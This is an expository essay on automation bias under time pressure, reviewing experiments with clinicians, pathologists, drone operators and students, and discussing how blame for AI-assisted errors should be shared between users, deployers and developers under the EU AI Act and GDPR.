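*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving people AI advice. Some participants saw the advice together with the problem, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The participants, who were paid and took part online, chose medicines for sick aliens. They used each alien's symptoms and its own set of treatment rules to work out which medicine covered the most symptoms. The best medicine scored a full point, and a second-best one that still worked scored half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% by itself.

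Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the whole session, and the other showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, with no penalty for taking longer. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the proportion of flawed recommendations that participants followed, counting both wrong and second-best recommendations as flawed.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the advice came first, the clocks raised over-reliance only from 51% to 56%, which could easily have been chance. But people who had worked with the clocks kept up the faster pace after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If radiologists behave the same way, staff may keep hurrying even after a clinic lengthens its slots.

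The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either 20 minutes with the clocks or 20 minutes without them.

| What participants saw | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
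| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice before answering, well beyond what chance would explain. It rose less among people who answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues call that increase marginal.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been reasonable. Without help, participants who weren't rushed scored 66%, close to the AI's 70%, but those under time pressure scored only 51%, so they had much more to gain from the AI's advice. People who saw the advice first nearly halved their time per puzzle, and their scores fell by only three percentage points.

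Some people were consistently more prone to over-reliance than others. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would over-rely in the second half of the session from their behavior in the first, but personality questionnaires were little help. Some hurried participants saw the advice first on some puzzles and had to answer first on others. Among these participants, the half who over-relied most scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first. This suggests showing the advice first to some users and asking others to answer first, but the analysis was exploratory and covered a small part of the sample.

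### Time to look and time to reconsider

A 20-second limit might leave the radiologist less time to examine the scan herself, or less time to consider what the AI marked. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two periods separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants first did a spatial reasoning or counting task alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

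Whether less time for the first look made people rely more on the AI depended on the task. People generally stuck to their first answers, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them less likely to accept the AI's suggestion.

Rastogi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They showed people an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start of the task, and participants with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that *anchoring* explains both results. People tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, and they have less chance to move away from it when time is short. The first answer was the AI's in Rastogi's experiment and the participant's own in Cao's.

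In Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma experiment, clinicians usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with it. The AI's recommendation appeared at the end of a spoken report on the patient, when the clinicians had 30 seconds left and had often already decided. In 31 cases, a clinician had the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two switched to a wrong one. In 66 cases, a clinician had the wrong answer before a right recommendation appeared, and only 15 switched to the right one. Everyone worked under the same time limits, so we can't tell how much of this was due to time pressure.

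Time pressure can lead to different errors depending on when a radiologist sees the AI's mark. If the mark is already there when she opens the scan, she may not have time to question it. If she has to give her own answer first and misses a tumour that the AI then detects, she may not have time to correct her mistake.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

The experiment closest to the radiologist's job is in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight pathology experts, just over half with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI's prediction beside them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer. These images blurred after three quarters of the time, but the pathologists could still answer after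 the timer ran out.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first says 40% and the AI says 60%, a final answer of 50% gives a reliance of 0.5, and a final answer of 55% gives 0.75. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. The formula does not distinguish between moves towards good advice and moves towards bad advice.

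They had also expected time pressure to increase confirmation bias, which here means that pathologists give the AI more weight when it agrees with their own mistaken estimate. In their first test, for every extra ten points between a pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the final answer was about 6.5 points further from the AI's without the timer and 5.6 with it. They interpret the lower figure as weaker confirmation bias.

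That interpretation is doubtful. A pathologist who gave the AI the same weight whether or not it agreed with her would produce the same kind of pattern, and giving it slightly more weight under time pressure would produce the drop. Rosbach and colleagues recognise this weakness and use a second test to check for confirmation bias directly. In that test, the AI did have more influence when it agreed with the pathologist, but they don't report the results separately for hurried answers. The drop may just be the increase in reliance measured another way.

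In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) examine what happened when the AI was wrong, in what seems to be the same experiment. The AI improved performance overall and reduced the damage done by time pressure. But pathologists abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Pathologists made 560 estimates with AI help, so even if the 7% refers to all of them, it comes to about 40 cases, and a moderate change in frequency would be hard to detect with so few. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

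A timer on each image also differs from the time pressure pathologists normally face. As the 2024 paper acknowledges, they usually have a pile of specimens to get through and can decide which ones to spend longer on.

### Drone operators with four seconds

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested much shorter limits on 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the morally hard scenarios, an attack offered a military advantage but posed a high risk to civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation.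 If they didn't answer in time, the next scenario began.

Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on decisions to attack, that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 60% of the hard ones and 2% of the clearly wrong ones. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would increase over-reliance, and they suggest in their discussion that the results fit this prediction. But they give no figures for how often participants followed wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that time pressure increased over-reliance.

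Felt responsibility did change. Participants rated it after each decision from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible). The average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had four, and in the hard scenarios it fell from 74 to 70. These differences were statistically significant, but hurried participants with an AI still felt largely responsible.

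*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar drone task with cadets and officers, tested over-reliance directly by including obviously wrong suggestions. With AI help, participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to reassess their responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

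People can reject an obviously wrong suggestion quickly, so the result may not apply to less obvious cases, such as a faint tumour. The right decision in the hard scenarios isn't always clear either. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers kept 15 scenarios in which at least one of five expert officers would have attacked, and these officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. The 2025 study used the same three types of scenario in sets of the same size. The two studies may overlap, so counting them as independent results would be unwise.

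### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make it harder for people to accept AI advice too readily by using *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick, automatic response so that the user has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021. One of their designs made people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and another showed the recommendation only if they clicked to request it. Other designs delay the advice.

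Buçinca and colleagues found that forced deliberation reduced over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it did so more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice, which can even make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. In five studies with a total of 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This seriously limits their use in scan reading, where properly checking a "clear" result may mean reading the whole scan.

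In the 2021 experiment, forced deliberation most helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort. Such people tend to do better at demanding tasks anyway.

How much time answering first adds depends on how hurried people already are. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, answering before seeing the advice took only three seconds longer than seeing the advice first when there were no clocks, but 14 seconds longer with the clocks. At the speeds measured with the clocks, someone answering first would finish about 65 puzzles an hour instead of 88. Answering first reduced over-reliance from 59% to 44%, but the score was only two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

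The small gain is a little surprising. Four in ten recommendations were flawed, so a 15-percentage-point drop in over-reliance means participants followed about six fewer flawed recommendations per 100 puzzles. Giving the best answer in all six cases would have added three to six points. Some participants who avoided the AI's mistakes probably made their own, or lost points by rejecting good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues report that holding back the AI's advice, or asking people for a provisional answer first, can make them less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

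Users also tend to dislike the extra work. Mastrianni and colleagues note that people in medical and other settings found systems with forcing less useful. In another study, eye doctors objected to safeguards against bias that added steps, such as having to justify some decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that in earlier research, stricter forcing led to better decisions but lower usability ratings. A clinic that chooses a design by surveying its radiologists may therefore pick one that protects patients less well.

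Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three kinds of forced deliberation all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Another study showed participants only part of the AI's solution and had them finish the work. These participants followed fewer wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

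Showing advice only on some cases can also increase over-reliance. When Swaroop and colleagues mixed puzzles with and without advice, participants without time pressure over-relied on advice shown before they answered more than people who always received it did. This difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because everyone was already relying heavily on the AI.

### Sources of the conflict

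Anchoring explains why the order of advice matters, but not all the disagreements. Tasks also differ in how quickly a person can see that the AI is wrong. Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. People given 12 seconds noticed fewer of the system's mistakes than people given 25. The extra time helped people check the advice in that task, but it would make little difference if an error were obvious within two seconds.

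More time may not be enough for people to catch an AI's mistake if the mistake is hard to see. In Levy and colleagues' study of clinical annotation, participants spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. They may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

It also matters how accurate the AI is compared with a hurried user. If it is right far more often than she would be in four seconds, it is sensible for her to follow it more under pressure, and an experiment that records only how often she followed it will make her look worse than she is. If the AI is poor, the same behaviour will cause more errors. The AI's accuracy on the cases that users find hard may also differ from its accuracy over the whole experiment.

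Researchers use the word "reliance" for different measures. Rieger and Manzey's study of airport-style luggage screening gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a warning about over-reliance, because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people rely on automation less under time pressure. Both descriptions could be right, since people in a hurry can accept too much bad advice and still accept less advice overall than they would with more time.

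### From reliance to blame

When the recommendation came first, hurried participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study followed 59% of flawed recommendations, and unhurried participants followed 41%. If time pressure never made anyone reject bad advice that they would otherwise have accepted, it accounts for 18 of every 59 flawed recommendations that hurried participants followed. There is then about a 30% chance that time pressure made the difference in a given case. But we can't tell from these rates whether a particular hurried participant would have followed the advice anyway.

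They also can't show whether she sensibly trusted the AI over her own hurried judgement or just didn't bother to read the puzzle. And we can't infer from the 30% who should be held responsible for the hurry, which in the radiologist's case depends on why she had only 20 seconds.

Recording the radiologist's answer both before and after she sees the AI's advice would provide better evidence about a single scan. If she first marked it as suspicious and changed her answer after the AI called it clear, the AI's advice almost certainly contributed to the miss. If she had already marked it as clear, she made the mistake before seeing the AI's advice on that scan, although the AI's agreement may have stopped her from looking again.

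But the clinic could also use that log unfairly. If it added the extra step but kept the 20-second schedule, she would have even less time than before, and her first answer would be a guess. In an inquiry a year later, that guess would look like her independent judgement.

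## Automation bias as a fault of the user or of the design

Even with a full minute for each scan, the radiologist might accept a wrong answer because a computer gave it. Psychologists who studied this tendency in aircraft cockpits distinguished two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire alarm. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

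Whether the radiologist made a commission or an omission error depends partly on the software. The clinic's AI marks every scan as clear or suspicious, so she made a commission error by following an explicit wrong answer. If the AI only circled suspicious areas, and had circled nothing on this scan, missing the same tumour would have been an omission error.

### Bias, complacency and justified trust

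Complacency is failing to monitor a system because one assumes, without good reason, that it is working. Some researchers treat complacency and automation bias as two forms of one problem, but the difference can matter for blame. A complacent radiologist barely looks at the scan, while one with automation bias in the narrower sense may look carefully, see a shadow, and dismiss it because the AI marked the scan as clear.

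Neither describes a radiologist who justifiably trusts an AI with a better record than hers and is unlucky this time. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how reliable the AI was and how long a check would have taken. If the AI was wrong on one scan in 10,000, a radiologist who spent a minute checking each scan would need about 167 hours to find each error, even if she never missed one. At the clinic, full checks prevent 6 errors in every 100 scans, or one for every 17 minutes of checking. Skipping the check is sensible in the first case and hard to justify in the second, unless the schedule leaves no time for it.

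### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, and must also watch the machine, which is exhausting. They get little practice at the routine work but have to take over in rare emergencies, when they most need the skill. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before.

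Some recent evidence supports her worry about practice. HIFA's *Dr Bot* (2025), a forum post with extracts from a Medscape article, describes a Polish study of doctors who had become used to AI-assisted colonoscopy. When they later worked without the AI, they appeared to be about 20% worse at spotting polyps and other abnormalities. If the radiologist's skills fade in the same way, her failure to catch the AI's mistake is partly a result of the clinic's decision to have her use it on every scan. The clinic could have given her regular sessions without it.

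### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button.

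Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so whenever the aid disagreed with the gauges or map, they had a better source on the same screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students therefore noticed 59% of the events, although Skitka's discussion gives 65%. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

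The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. So an organisation could have good reason to introduce such an aid and still have to deal with the new errors it causes.

On average, the students underestimated the share of events the aid announced, putting it at 81% when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more errors, but this correlation can't show whether the attitude caused the errors.

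Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Half the crews were pairs, and half were people working alone. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some learned that they had to, and others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each.

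Only teaching people about the errors helped. Crews with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 for crews told they must check. The training didn't reduce omission errors. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, though the second person also had multiplication problems to do. A clinic that adds "Always check the AI's answer" to its handbook may therefore change who is blamed for missed tumours without reducing the number its radiologists miss.

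### Does accountability help?

People often defend blaming users by arguing that blame makes users more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested a version of this idea on pilots used to computerised cockpits. Making the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

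In another experiment from the same line of research, holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. The results may differ because professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. The same is probably true of radiologists.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing the information they would have expected, even when it hadn't been there. An inquiry into the missed tumour should be cautious about the radiologist's account of what she saw on the scan, even if she is being honest.

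### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

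| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily led into rating an image as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

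These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, so correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy as much as wrong ones lowered it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, which the researchers then made wrong 30% of the time. Some of what the experiment measures as bias may therefore be reasonable trust in an AI that suddenly got worse.

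Omission errors occur in mammography too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye-tracking showed they also spent less time looking at these cases. This suggests that many of the readers were failing to gather the evidence more than they were weighing it badly.

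### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

A language model can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

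Doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, the drop on those cases would be about 28 points if the others were unaffected. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, though they didn't have to.

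The trial shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias. It can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without AI either, so part of the difference between the groups could be because one group lost the benefit of good advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals partly fills this gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy well below what they achieved without AI.

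The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on which decisions researchers count. Rosbach and colleagues found a 7% rate among pathologists by dividing the 38 correct judgements that became wrong by all 560 judgements made with AI help. (Another 29 went from wrong to right.) In most of the 560, the AI could not have turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, because either the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong.

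In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues counted only the decisions where following the AI's advice could do harm. Each of the 46 doctors, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of those where the AI could have misled the doctor.

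When doctors thought that at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and doctors whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. Still, these doctors looked at the evidence, as a careful user should, and in some cases it misled them.

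Results from real clinics may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying its assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an occasional serious mistake, which the other trials tested.

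### The argument from foreseeability

These results support an argument for holding the developer and deployer responsible for errors that look at first like the user's own:

1. If most competent users make a certain error under known conditions, the developer and deployer can foresee it.
2. A party that can foresee a harm, and can prevent it more cheaply than anyone else, ought to prevent it.
3. The developer or deployer can often prevent these errors more cheaply than users can.
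4. So when they don't, they are responsible for the harm that follows.

Step 1 is well supported in general. Researchers have reported the bias for decades, and the EU's AI Act names it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Most users followed the wrong advice in Skitka's first experiment and in the mammography study, while most of the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted it. A developer therefore can't rely on an error rate measured elsewhere and should test its product on the kind of people who will use it.

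*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial with AI-trained doctors, provides the best evidence for step 3. It randomly assigned 72 doctors to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the average from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

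A developer has to build such a display only once, and running it takes none of the doctors' time. To get the same protection by checking for themselves, users would have to stay alert on every case for years. But the traffic light is also an automated signal, so a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could do as much damage as a convincing citation. An average result doesn't show how often that happened. Other simple changes have no effect, as Skitka found with the word "Verify".

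The deployer can also act on causes outside the software. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the 2025 trial, lists long shifts and reduced vigilance among the factors that may make doctors accept AI output uncritically. A clinic can change the length of a radiologist's shifts, over which she has little control.

By this argument, the developer and deployer have a duty and are to blame if they neglect it. That alone doesn't make the user less to blame. To excuse her, we would also have to show that she couldn't have avoided the error with reasonable effort.

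### The professional's duty to guard against a known bias

Defenders of user responsibility can reply that if the bias is well known, the radiologist should know about it too. Surgical teams count swabs because they know people lose track of them during long operations. A surgeon who skipped the count and left a swab inside a patient couldn't excuse himself by saying that forgetting is human. Most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, and we still blame a driver who hits somebody while speeding. So an error isn't excusable just because most users make it.

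This is right about standards, but the reply also depends on people having a precaution that works and time to take it, as the team does when the hospital gives it time to count swabs. It is less clear what a radiologist can do about automation bias. Telling Skitka's students to check did not significantly help them, and those who learned about the bias still followed more than two in six wrong instructions. One promising precaution is to read the scan before looking at the AI's answer. A radiologist who never does this has a weak excuse if the software allows it and the schedule leaves time for it. But if the AI's mark is already on the image when it opens, she can't take that precaution, and the reply is much weaker.

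### A novice and an expert

Imagine that a trainee in her second month and a consultant with 20 years' experience each look at a scan, with a full minute to do so, and accept the AI's wrong answer. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists got about four in five images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. If the trainee's chances were similar, she did what most trainees would have done. The clinic could have expected this and had a senior colleague read her scans as well. Under her professional duty, she is responsible only if she failed to do something a trainee can do, such as asking for help with a shadow that worried her.

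The consultant has less of an excuse, because almost half of the very experienced radiologists rated the image correctly despite a wrong suggestion, and she has had 20 years to learn how readers go wrong. But since more than half of the experts failed, her mistake alone doesn't show that she was less careful than a competent colleague. An inquiry would have to ask how visible the tumour was and how she examined the scan. The clinic could foresee that experts would make errors too, so it can't use her experience to justify having no safeguards.

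Bainbridge's argument complicates the contrast, because a consultant who has read every scan with AI for the last ten years may have lost part of the skill that her title implies. If the clinic never offered her practice without the AI, it should take responsibility for some of that loss. If it offered monthly sessions and she always chose not to go, her lack of skill is a poor excuse.

### Rejecting good advice

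Users can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that they should have followed, as Douer and Meyer's students did. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right in 171 decisions, and in 61 of these (36%) the doctor didn't adopt the AI's answer. The doctors gave in to bad advice at almost the same rate (35%), but this led to only 17 wrong answers, because the AI was more often right when they disagreed.

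With the AI's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Based on the counts, they would have scored 87.5% if they had copied every answer the AI gave, and 94% if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and doctors seeing real patients aren't given a list of possible answers.

Other trials fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and left others with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Some of the doctors may have rejected its good advice, and others may never have asked the right question. *AI Consilium*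 (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

Blaming users for every wrong answer they accept would make this worse. The better AI in the earlier example errs on 2% of scans by itself, and second-guessing it raises the error rate to 3%. Over 10,000 scans, a radiologist who always follows it makes 200 errors. One who second-guesses it might override 200 answers, 50 of them wrong and 150 right. She then makes 300 errors, because she accepted 150 wrong answers and rejected 150 right ones. If the clinic disciplines staff only for accepting wrong answers, second-guessing reduces the cases against her from 200 to 150, but 100 more patients get a wrong result.

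A clinic may not notice the harm when a radiologist rejects an AI's correct "clear", because the healthy patient has a needle biopsy, gets good news and is probably grateful. If she accepts a wrong "clear", the patient eventually returns with cancer and somebody looks up who signed the report. To judge its radiologists fairly, the clinic would have to look for unnecessary biopsies as well as missed cancers, and ask in both cases whether the decision made sense given what the radiologist could see and what she knew about the AI.

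## Human oversight as an assigned duty

Judging every decision on its merits takes time, so a clinic may prefer a simpler rule, such as adding oversight of the AI to a radiologist's job description. This gives her role responsibility, because catching the AI's mistakes is now her job, but it gives her no extra time, information or skill. Whether she is to blame for the mistakes she misses still depends on whether she could have done that job.

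### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, lending and recruitment. It divides the work between the "provider", usually the developer, and the deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

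An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member didn't reduce errors, but those pairs worked together, so two separate checks may work better.

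The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

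Neither article mentions time. Time could reasonably count as part of the "necessary support", since a trained radiologist with full authority to override the AI still can't oversee it on a scan she has no time to read. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so a clinic could argue that it can decide how to schedule its radiologists. That argument would be much weaker if the developer's instructions required a radiologist to fully check every scan the AI marks as clear, because the clinic has to follow those instructions.

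*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14 requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention the bias, although deployers control the shifts and schedules that can make it worse. Awareness is also a modest aim, since the students Skitka studied still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the bias.

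Both articles assign duties to organisations, not to the overseer, whose duties come from her contract and her profession. If an inspector found that nobody could realistically check scans at the clinic's pace, he would have a case under the Act against the clinic, and perhaps the developer, but not against the radiologist.

None of these duties apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, which probably include the radiologist's AI as a medical device. The provider's duties under Article 14 start on the same dates.

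### When the human step is only nominal

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives organisations a reason to add a human to a decision even if that person does very little. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

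Regulators reject a literal reading of the rule, under which it wouldn't cover a bank whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal the computer suggests. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the UK's data protection regulator, which says that a decision can still fall under Article 22 after a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

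The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

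The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had reached the score and the bank generally wouldn't know. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

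The ruling stops a company from avoiding its duties by pointing to a human later in the process who nearly always does what the company's system suggests. It doesn't set a general test for when that human's role is only nominal. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. The court didn't have to decide how often a bank employee must disagree with a score, or how carefully she must read the file.

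If the radiologist reports whatever the AI has marked in almost every case, a patient could similarly argue against the clinic that the AI's mark was the real decision. The clinic would reply that a doctor had looked at the scan. According to Green, some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. But frequent agreement, like a low ResQu score, can also occur when a careful radiologist uses an excellent AI.

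### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that a human must keep some discretion, and seven require the human's involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
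2. People can't reliably provide this oversight.
3. So the condition doesn't remove the risks.
4. But it reassures the public and gives the organisation someone to blame.
5. So oversight policies help to legitimise flawed systems.

People overseeing algorithms have erred both by trusting them too much and by overriding them wrongly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that assess the risk of releasing a defendant, in many cases keeping people in jail whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

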